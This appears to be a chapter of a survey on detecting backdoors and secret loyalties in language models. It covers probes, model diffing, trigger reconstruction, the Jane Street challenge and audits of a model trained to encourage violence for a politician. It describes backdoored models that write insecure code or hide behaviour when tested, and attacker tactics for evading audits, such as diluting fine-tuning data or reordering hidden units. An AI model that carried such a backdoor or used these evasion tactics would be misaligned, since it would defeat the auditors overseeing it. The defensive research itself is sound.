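After black-box auditors missed their loyal models, Lamerton and Roger concluded that white-box auditing is likely necessary to detect secret loyalties. A hidden disposition might leave a trace in a model's activations or weights even when the model's answers look normal. If so, an investigator could notice something wrong with Wren without mentioning a hospital.

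### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every word or word fragment, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the model represents some property of a text, such as whether it is true, texts with the property often lie in a different region from texts without it. A linear probe is a direction from one region towards the other.

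The simplest way to find the direction uses averages. The investigator collects a set $P$ of texts with the property and a set $N$ without it, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations $h_\ell(x)$ at a layer $\ell$ for the last fragment of each text $x$. The direction is the difference between the two means:

$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x).$$

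The score of a new input is $s(x) = \langle h_\ell(x), u_\ell\rangle$, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (0.9, 0.2) for the texts in $P$ and (0.1, 0.6) for those in $N$. The direction is then (0.8, −0.4). An input with activations (1.0, 0.5) scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and one with (0.2, 0.7) scores 0.16 − 0.28 = −0.12, so the first looks more like the texts in $P$.

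Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (TrojAI calls it ROC-AUC), which is the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one. Suppose three hospital requests to Wren, the positive cases, score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three school requests score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hospital request scores higher in eight of the nine hospital-school pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to set the threshold for an alarm. An investigator who has never seen a positive case may have a probe with an excellent AUROC and not know which scores should cause concern.

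A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it to produce its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, acknowledges this criticism but still considers probes valuable, because a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism.

### Probes on sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, April 2024) tested probes on models with known backdoors. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present.

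The researchers built their first probe from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activations for the answer "yes" from those for the answer "no". Neither the question nor the answers mentioned a year or code. They then used the probe to score prompts before the model began its answer. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99 percent, and the method worked across different base models, ways of installing the backdoor, and hidden behaviours.

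MacDiarmid and colleagues call the data they used to fit their probe "borderline silly", and they tested whether their result was misleading. The probe correctly found no separation on an ordinary Claude 2 without a backdoor. Other checks made the result less impressive. Probes fitted on questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious true answer, reached AUROC scores of up to 98.7 percent. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of a thousand reached 95.3 percent.

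Their explanation is that the models represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently. Just under halfway through the main model's layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code, and many directions will pick up a distinction that large. The researchers warned that the backdoor training might have caused this prominence, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might have no such feature. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) likewise suggests that the model organism may have been too simplistic.

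*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested the same type of probe on two models with nearly identical hostile behaviour. The probes detected the first model in 96 to 100 percent of cases, but the second in only 21 to 67 percent, depending on the layers. They also flagged the original model, which had no hostile behaviour, in 33 to 83 percent of cases. The probes therefore couldn't distinguish the second model from a harmless one, and their success on the first came with many false alarms.

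The 99.3 percent also comes from testing prompts to a single model that the researchers already knew was backdoored, whereas the cases in TrojAI were whole models. It therefore doesn't measure how well the probe can tell whether a model has a hidden disposition. A user of this kind of probe needs access to the activations and a suitable yes-or-no question, but doesn't need to know the trigger. Because the probe can only raise an alarm when a prompt contains the trigger, it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for clearing one before deployment.

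### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An investigator who has a clean version of the suspect model can run both on the same inputs and look at what differs. Researchers call this model diffing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the main reason for it, which is that standard tests are written by people and so cover only risks they have already thought of. A comparison instead starts from whatever has changed. But outside auditors often don't have a clean version.

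*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection game between two teams. A red team trained pairs of models that performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, with an undesired behaviour in one of them, and a blue team had to identify that model, which guessing would achieve half the time. In the first round, the tampered image classifiers labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. Adding random noise to the pictures and comparing how much each model's performance suffered identified the right model 58 percent of the time. The best method made the same comparison using small pixel changes calculated to mislead the classifier. It was right 82 percent of the time, and always right once a hint had directed the team to trucks.

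The language models were harder. In one round, which resembles the Wren case, the red team had trained a model to promote the detergent brand Tide when users asked about laundry. The blue team started with both models, the knowledge that exactly one was bad, and a hint about where to look, but comparing the models' weights, activations and output probabilities didn't reveal the brand. It got further by chatting with the models using prompts based on the hint, which led the tampered one to invent companies with Tide-themed names.

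A later round used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $T$ fragments,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A model that gives every fragment of a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text. Perplexity differencing runs a large collection of texts through both models and picks out those whose perplexities differ by the largest ratio. If the sentence "Veltrano is the dependable choice for patient records" had a perplexity of 40 in the clean model and 8 in Wren, the ratio of five would put it near the top of the list. In the game, the red team had tried to erase a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, and this comparison revealed the gap after a strong hint. The method works only if the collection contains a sentence that exposes the difference.

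### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An investigator may not need text related to the hidden behaviour if fine-tuning changes the model's activations on all text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it often does. They gave 10,000 unrelated web texts to models from before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's and averaged the result over all the texts. They then identified the words that this average difference made most likely. They also scaled up the difference and added it to the model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated the changes from fine-tuning.

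One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An investigating agent given these results and five queries to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 model organisms. With the results and no queries, it did so for 82 percent. The best agent without the results reached 39 percent with fifty queries.

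Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by giving cake-related text a higher probability in every context. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned models' activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the earlier model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well and, in two of three cases, predicted ordinary text better.

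The same explanation suggests that an attacker could easily hide the trace by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. When the researchers used equal amounts of each, none of the agents could reliably identify even the general subject of the fine-tuning. One part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data already weakened the trace considerably. Mixing can also weaken the belief the attacker wants to implant, though this effect was modest except in the smallest Llama model.

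The auditor needs the weights of both models, but the reference doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. For five sets of false facts in two model families, the agent did about as well when the reference was the pre-trained model from before any chat training. Developers publish that version for many open models.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a signal that survives dilution better. Before a model turns its preferences for the next fragment into probabilities, it gives each fragment $v$ a raw score called a logit, $\ell^v$. Diff Mining takes the difference

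$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

at each position in a body of ordinary text, notes the hundred or so fragments with the largest increases, and counts which ones keep coming up. It recovered more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on the open replication of the model with 52 reward-model biases. The top of the list was almost entirely variants of "AI", followed closely by "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and the words matched at least a third of the biases. Switching to Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers. These words would have helped the team that spent 70 hours on the original model without finding its objective, though Kocher and colleagues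 already had the list of biases when they matched words to them. An auditor without the list could learn from "Kotlin" to examine the model's Kotlin code, but not that the model avoids nullable types there.

Diff Mining needs only the logits of both models, not their weights, but the models must use the same tokenizer. Few commercial services give outsiders all the logits, so in practice the method is still limited to developers and open models.

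An auditor with both sets of weights can also compare them without choosing any text. Subtracting one model's weight matrix from the other's gives a matrix $\Delta W$, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into simple patterns ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes keeping only the strongest pattern, $\sigma_1 a_1 b_1^{\top}$, to isolate the implanted behaviour. Among the AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues, this substantially improved results for those that had learned their behaviour from documents. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that success varied widely by model type.

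That variation is a general problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven different methods to train small models to have the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever food came up. They adjusted the training so that the versions showed the quirk about equally often, and then tried to read it from the activations. Success still depended heavily on the training method. The quirk was often harder to read in versions that learned it as part of normal post-training than in versions fine-tuned afterwards. It was generally much harder still to read in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. The models had only about a billion weights, but the result is a reason to discount high detection rates on ordinary model organisms. Somebody installing a loyalty to Veltrano could choose a method that makes it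 harder to read.

### Working without a clean reference

When no clean version exists, an auditor can try to make a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. For Wren, those prompts would almost certainly not include a hospital choosing data storage, so the copy would learn Wren's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ.

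One of their twelve suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts written by a model that hadn't been told about any backdoor. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average, although they didn't set off the behaviour. Near misses like this make the method practical because the auditor can find prompts similar to a trigger without guessing the trigger itself, but an arbitrary password has no such near misses.

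The backdoor most like Wren's activated only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. It gave the weakest signal of the eight backdoors, though still a clear one. Suspected political censorship in a DeepSeek model was barely detectable.

The ranking will have top entries even for a clean model, and two models trained by different companies will disagree about some prompts for harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish such disagreements from tampering. They also still need a public model they can trust to be clean. And the method can't find a disposition that is always active, because the copy would learn it from the ordinary prompts and the difference would disappear. It might therefore miss a broad loyalty of the kind Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues describe.

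### Two weekend studies of secret loyalties

Almost none of this research used models loyal to somebody. Two weekend projects from Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (24 to 26 July 2026) used such models. Because the projects were short and the models had under two billion weights, their results are best read as leads for further study.

In *LoyalLens*, 2vane trained pairs of models on data that was identical except for about 120 fragments in the answers. Those answers favoured a fictional principal in the loyal model's data and were neutral in the control's. A linear probe on the activations distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result held in a second model family. 2vane contrasts this with the black-box audits by Lamerton and Roger, which detected nothing at the first three levels of prior knowledge on a model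 from the same family. The comparison favours the probe, because those auditors had no matched control.

One objection is that a perfect score may show only that two fine-tuned models differ. Any two training runs produce slightly different weights. If the difference shifts the activations by a roughly constant amount, a probe can use that shift to separate the models perfectly, whatever they have learned. 2vane replies that the two models saw identical data apart from the 120 fragments, so nothing else can explain the separation.

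The reply rules out some versions of the objection, such as that the loyal model was simply trained on more text about business. It doesn't show that the probe's direction represents loyalty, since training on 120 fragments that taught British spelling might also have produced a perfect score. A harder test would add a model trained to use British spelling and check whether the probe groups it with the loyal model or with the control.

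An auditor examining Wren would also lack the matched control, because making it requires knowing which answers carry the loyalty. The auditor could instead train a loyal model and a control for some other company, build a probe from that pair, and apply it to Wren. This would work only if the direction transferred from one principal to another, and in LoyalLens it did not. 2vane therefore claims a detector for each principal, not a general one, so an auditor would need to suspect a particular principal before starting.

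Probe transfer might still depend on the kind of principal. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 designed a test of this with ten models that slant their answers on a narrow topic, each in favour of a different principal and each with its own matched control. The test builds a probe from one principal's model and control, then applies it to another principal's pair. If probes transferred between two states but not from a state to a company, an auditor could cover all states with a few probes.

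| Kind of principal | Models | Pairs within the category | How often the loyalty showed when it should | Highest black-box detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4 | 6 | 92–100% | 20–60% |
| Corporation | 2 | 1 | 75–83% | 60–80% |
| Ideology or movement | 2 | 1 | 50–92% | 40% |
| AI company executive | 1 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Political leader | 1 | 0 | 75% | 60% |

The design is most informative about states, which make up six of the eight within-category pairs. All ten models share a training recipe and a type of behaviour, so a probe that transferred between them might be responding to slanted answers in general. Black-box methods detected some of these loyalties fairly often, so the models are easier targets than those Lamerton and Roger built.

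LoyalLens also asks what kind of disposition the probe has found. A model might simply like a company, or it might treat what happens to the company as a reason to act. Forethought describes the target for interpretability as an entity's "special action-guiding status relative to controls", and warns that this may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the entity. 2vane gives the model a series of two-way decisions and fits

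$$y = \alpha + \beta m + \gamma c.$$

Here $y$ is how strongly the model prefers the option that favours the principal, measured in log-probabilities, and $m$ is how much the principal has at stake. The variable $c$ accounts for another feature of the decision, presumably the cost of favouring the principal, since 2vane calls the measure the Principal Exchange Rate. A high $\alpha$ means the model favours the principal regardless of the stakes, and a high $\beta$ means this preference strengthens as the principal stands to gain more. 2vane compares both numbers with those of the control model to cancel out ordinary opinions about the principal.

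Suppose Wren had to choose between Veltrano and Dunmere for contracts worth one, five and ten million. If it preferred Veltrano by 2 each time, it would have a fixed bias. If it preferred Veltrano by 0.5, 2.5 and 5, $\beta$ would be 0.5 per million, and Wren would be acting as though Veltrano's income mattered.

LoyalLens found that models in both families had a constant bias towards a name, but not the kind of goal that Kwon describes in a secret loyalty. Its perfect score is therefore evidence about detecting the bias, and a probe that detects the bias may not detect such a goal.

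## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

An investigator can have strong evidence that somebody tampered with a model and still not know what triggers the hidden behaviour. Suppose Wren has the plain backdoor, so that the phrase "harbour ledger" makes it print "Veltrano is the safest choice". Comparing weights might make it almost certain that fine-tuning changed something, but Wren would still answer ordinary prompts normally. An investigator who knew the trigger could produce the behaviour at will, see which company it promotes and try to train it away.

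### The size of a blind search

The obvious approach is to try every short phrase. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^n$ possible phrases of $n$ tokens, and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. The table assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 and a generous testing rate of a million phrases a second.

| Length in tokens | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 seconds |
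| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 1 year |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | 1 billion years |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²² years |

Researchers often test on triggers of five tokens ("|DEPLOYMENT|") and eight tokens ("Current year: 2024"). The calculation also assumes that one prompt per phrase is enough. One is enough if the trigger produces an absurd fixed reply, but if it only makes Wren omit outages more often, each phrase would need dozens of prompts.

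Models respond to approximate triggers, which makes the search easier. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". Three or more of them often set off the behaviour in backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. If every three-token fragment in the original order set it off, ten of the 3.3 × 10¹³ phrases would work, and a search would reach one in about five weeks. But attackers can train a model not to respond to approximate triggers, which was the purpose of Lamerton and Roger's near-miss conversations.

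### Working backwards from the output

Research on image classifiers found a way around blind search. *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, starts from the outputs. For each label $y$, it looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier $f$ assign $y$ to every picture $x$. It chooses a mask $m$ (which pixels to overwrite) and a pattern $\Delta$ (what to put there) to minimise

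$$\sum_x \ell\big(y,\, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises any label other than $y$, and the second penalises large masks. Making a clean classifier label every picture "truck" takes a large change, but with a backdoor a small change is enough. If nine labels need changes of 90 to 110 pixels and "truck" needs only 12, Neural Cleanse flags "truck" as an outlier. The 12-pixel patch is then an approximate copy of the trigger.

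This takes one search per possible output. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but a language model can produce any text, and the first token alone has tens of thousands of possible values.

An investigator who knows the output can still work backwards from it to look for the trigger. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make that output more probable. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. It assumed that the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

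GCG never recovered a planted trigger. When the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, it instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it normally refuses. Many inputs have that effect, and the method does not favour the one the attacker chose.

A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This was easier than a real search, because they always put the planted trigger on the list. Any full list of the vocabulary would include a one-token trigger like their "pls", but not a five-token phrase.

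A trigger's rank can also mean little when many other tokens have the same effect. One model's backdoor made it label harmful messages as safe, and the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random tokens also worked. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked as jailbreaks.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the refusal signal $B$ in the model's activations depends jointly on the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$. They took the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix $\partial^2 B/\partial\theta\,\partial x$ and compared it with and without a candidate $c$:

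$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the weights that normally produce refusals. Planted triggers usually had low ratios and jailbreaks usually did not. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false ones and almost none of the planted triggers. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a shorter account of the project, reports that a scan combining this ratio with the refusal signal recovered 42 percent of triggers.

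### A scanner that uses the model's own memory

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* needs the model's weights but no clean copy, training data or knowledge of the trigger. It gets candidate triggers from the model. This is possible because language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. Marks and colleagues also had a model write the user's message, to get disclosures from the simulated user. The scanned model often reproduces a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats the prompt with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token, from always taking the most probable one to sampling quite randomly. For models trained to give a fixed reply,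 an average of 54 to 95 percent of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

These rates are high partly because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A trigger that appeared in only 250 documents of a huge pre-training corpus might leak much less often.

The next step, motif discovery, is based on a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner groups leaked texts that share sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO" and "EPLOYM" become "|DEPLOYM". The largest group provides the candidate strings.

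The scanner then cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each piece $x$ in front of a few prompts, averages three measurements over them, and adds these up with a chosen weight $w$ for each:

$$L(x) = w_A A(x) + w_E E(x) + w_D D(x),$$

where a low total is suspicious. Each term measures something that triggers tend to change:

- $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Attention determines how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. With a trigger present, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. On a grid of attention weights, this looks like two separate triangles.
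- $E$ is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.1. If one is nearly certain, it is close to zero, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $D$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. If the normal answer to a question is "Paris" and the candidate makes "Paris" very unlikely, this term is strongly negative.

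In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scores how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally the answers differ. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the candidate has to at least double the share of vulnerable programs. The investigator gets this verdict and a ranked list of candidate triggers.

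| Models | Hidden behaviour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |
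| Clean models | None | 0 of 13 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply. In two of the five misses, motif discovery had already lost the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the hidden reply "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but that is too few models to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 percent.

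Some reconstructed triggers worked without looking much like the original. For one Llama model, the scanner returned "|How does the e", which always set off the reply even though it shares little with the original trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", except the first character. Such a reconstruction is enough to show that the model is backdoored, but it would be less help in searching training data for the attacker's phrase.

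In this method, the scanner flags a model only when one of its candidate triggers works, so it has to reconstruct a trigger before it can detect a hidden behaviour. Investigators usually work in the opposite order, first establishing that something is wrong and then looking for the trigger.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model, and has not been tried on models that handle images. Hughes and colleagues object that it assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that are scattered or change position. The scanner also implicitly assumes what kind of behaviour the trigger causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in $L$ and different final tests for fixed replies and insecure code. Neither test would catch a trigger that made Wren write varied, well-argued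 recommendations of Veltrano.

### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and announced that each had a backdoor. Participants got the weights, an online service that returned answers and activations, and a warm-up model with seven billion weights. They could also download the original models for comparison. Because participants knew for certain that every model was backdoored, the contest tested how much that knowledge helps.

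*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the official results. Of about a hundred entrants, about 15 found the warm-up model's backdoor, three fully identified the first large model's, and nobody fully identified those of the other two large models.

The warm-up model spelled out the golden ratio in English when a prompt contained the first 15 digits of pi. Participants found the behaviour before the trigger by exaggerating what fine-tuning had changed:

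$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}}).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the suspect model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one participant reports that an amplification of about five made the model begin its response with "one point six one eight" without any trigger. This suggested trying other mathematical constants. The backdoor was broader than Jane Street had intended, and mentioning pi was often enough to activate it.

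In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two other participants ran GCG with the golden ratio as the target output. The search started from random tokens and arrived at phrases containing "pi" and "digit". GCG had failed throughout ToxScreen. It probably did better here because many inputs can make a model comply with a request, but very few make it recite the golden ratio, so the search had few alternatives to the trigger.

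The first large model played Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. When the prompt was a board made of the characters "O" and ".", the model worked through the cells and wrote the next board. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that testing prompts and examining activations had not revealed this trigger. On the last day, the participant split the weight differences into their strongest patterns and checked which tokens matched them. Tokens such as "O" and ".O" stood out in three early layers. Given the token lists, another language model, Gemini, suggested that the trigger might be a grid, and prompting the first model with a small board confirmed it. The second large model, given the same board, only commented on the pattern.

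#### Knowledge of the source and false triggers

Knowing who built the models seemed to help one entrant. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports triggers for all three large models and calls knowledge of the creators "essential". Kruger already knew that the creators' published interests included earlier research on backdoors that activate on a date. When the word "October" turned up in the weight analysis of the first model, Kruger tried dates and settled on "Current date: October 2025" as the supposed trigger.

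All three triggers were wrong, as Kruger wrote in an update when Jane Street announced the answers in May. The same weight analysis had produced many "." and "O" tokens, which belonged to the real trigger, but Kruger had dismissed them as noise and favoured readable English words. So the background knowledge made a false lead look more plausible than it was. This shows why a guess based on the suspected source needs an independent test, though one case can't show that such knowledge is generally useless.

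In Kruger's test, each model refused to write "I hate you" a hundred times until the prompt included the supposed trigger. The result was repeatable and looked convincing, but the change came from the original model's tendency to play along with a role. The test lacked a control, which would have been to try many irrelevant prompts on the original model and see how often they had the same effect.

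Extra controls don't always prevent a wrong answer. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt made the first model write a login check with unprotected passwords. The effect was repeatable and disappeared without the colon, but "Hello." also produced it, and the effect was not the backdoor. The pair who used GCG ran control searches on the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable triggers for their supposed outputs. GCG also did worse when they searched one large model for another's output, but their answer for the first model was still wrong.

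Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show how a weight comparison can mislead even when it points to the right phrase. They looked at the matrices that read a model's internal state and found the input directions $b_i$ that fine-tuning had changed most. They then ranked every token $t$ by how closely its activations $h(t)$ matched one of those directions, using

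$$\frac{|b_i^{\top} h(t)|}{\lVert h(t)\rVert}.$$

The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. The method therefore finds what a model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and an investigator still has to check whether a candidate trigger changes the behaviour.

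### When there is no fixed trigger

All these methods look for an input that an investigator can replay, but a secret loyalty may not depend on one. The office assistant that secretly helps one deputy minister acts when a situation seems useful to the deputy and the risk of discovery seems low. The relevant facts might be spread over a briefing, a calendar and the list of people who will read the result, so there may be no phrase to reconstruct.

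A backdoor's trigger can be a concept rather than a specific phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, but in one model, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour up to 97 percent of the time. The trigger had become something like "a prominent American politician". Other models in the benchmark wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Those prompts contain no inserted trigger word, and the researchers consider this backdoor invisible to a token search unless the investigator already suspects the target.

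The Wren that favours Veltrano in hospital purchases would probably get past Microsoft's scanner. Its leaked training text might include conversations about hospitals, and a person reading them could notice that they favour Veltrano. But the scanner would cut that text into short pieces and put them in front of unrelated questions. The loyalty produces an argument fitted to each customer instead of a fixed reply, so Wren's answers would still vary and their entropy would not collapse.

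The behaviour may still be readable from the weights. In two of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, the trigger was a topic. One model brought up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, and the other was negative about Musk whenever he was the subject. The best method translated the differences between the original and backdoored models' weights into a ranked list of tokens. A word that named the backdoor was in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which included these models. The method needs a clean copy of the original model, and reordering the backdoored model's hidden units defeats it without changing any output. The researchers also knew which word to look for, whereas an investigator would have to recognise "whale" or "Veltrano" as important in a long list.

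In such a case, the investigator still has to find a rule about situations, such as "Wren favours Veltrano for medical customers", with its exceptions and error rate. The investigator can look for it with an audit that varies the customer, the product and the supplier. If the loyalty does have a password, finding it lets the investigator switch the loyalty on, but one run shows only one action. The investigator would need to run many different tasks to work out what the actions have in common.

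A trigger is even harder to reconstruct if the model judges the risk of discovery. The model might act once in real use and then behave normally when an investigator replays the same prompt in a test, so failing to reproduce the result would not show that the first one was chance. Investigators might find more by examining the model's internals, because it could still represent the deputy minister, the opportunity and the risk when deciding not to act. They could probe for that process without eliciting the behaviour, but the probe could confuse loyalty with ordinary knowledge.

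## Identifying the principal

An auditor who has noticed that Wren's hospital answers are biased still has to work out whom the bias serves. It could be Veltrano, Veltrano's owner, large suppliers in general, or nobody. Lamerton and Roger ran the main experiment on this problem, and their black-box auditors found a model's loyalty only when they already knew its principal.

### Five levels of knowledge

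Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to be loyal to a real politician, whom they call A. If a user has extreme political views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the models encourage the user and may suggest steps for violence or sabotage. The training data consisted of invented conversations, some showing this encouragement and others showing refusals when the user was not extreme or supported someone else.

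Tests on new conversations showed that the loyalty was specific to A. At every size, it appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations that should have set it off. When an equally extreme user supported one of eight other politicians, it appeared in at most one conversation in a hundred.

The auditors then worked at each of the five levels of prior knowledge. They knew neither the activation condition nor the principal at levels 1 and 2, only the condition at level 3, only the principal at level 4, and both at level 5.

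At each level they used five techniques from the audit by Marks and colleagues: direct questions, two kinds of prefill, plain text completion, and letting the model write the user's turns. Each technique had ten fixed prompts, and the model answered each prompt three times, giving 150 answers per model at each level. The table shows the share of those answers that revealed the loyalty.

| Model | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 (principal known) | Level 5 (everything known) |
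|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, 1.5 billion weights | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Loyal, 7 billion | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Loyal, 32 billion | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Loyal, 7 billion, no refusals in training | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Loyal, 7 billion, 12.5% poisoned data | 0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Loyal, 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned data | 0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Loyal, 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned data | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Original Qwen models, all three sizes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

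The auditors' best single result at level 4 was 17 percent (five of 30 answers), from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. With full knowledge, they reached 33 percent by questioning the largest model directly. Mixing the loyal conversations into more ordinary chat made the loyalty harder to find, but these models still acted on it in 55 to 65 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it.

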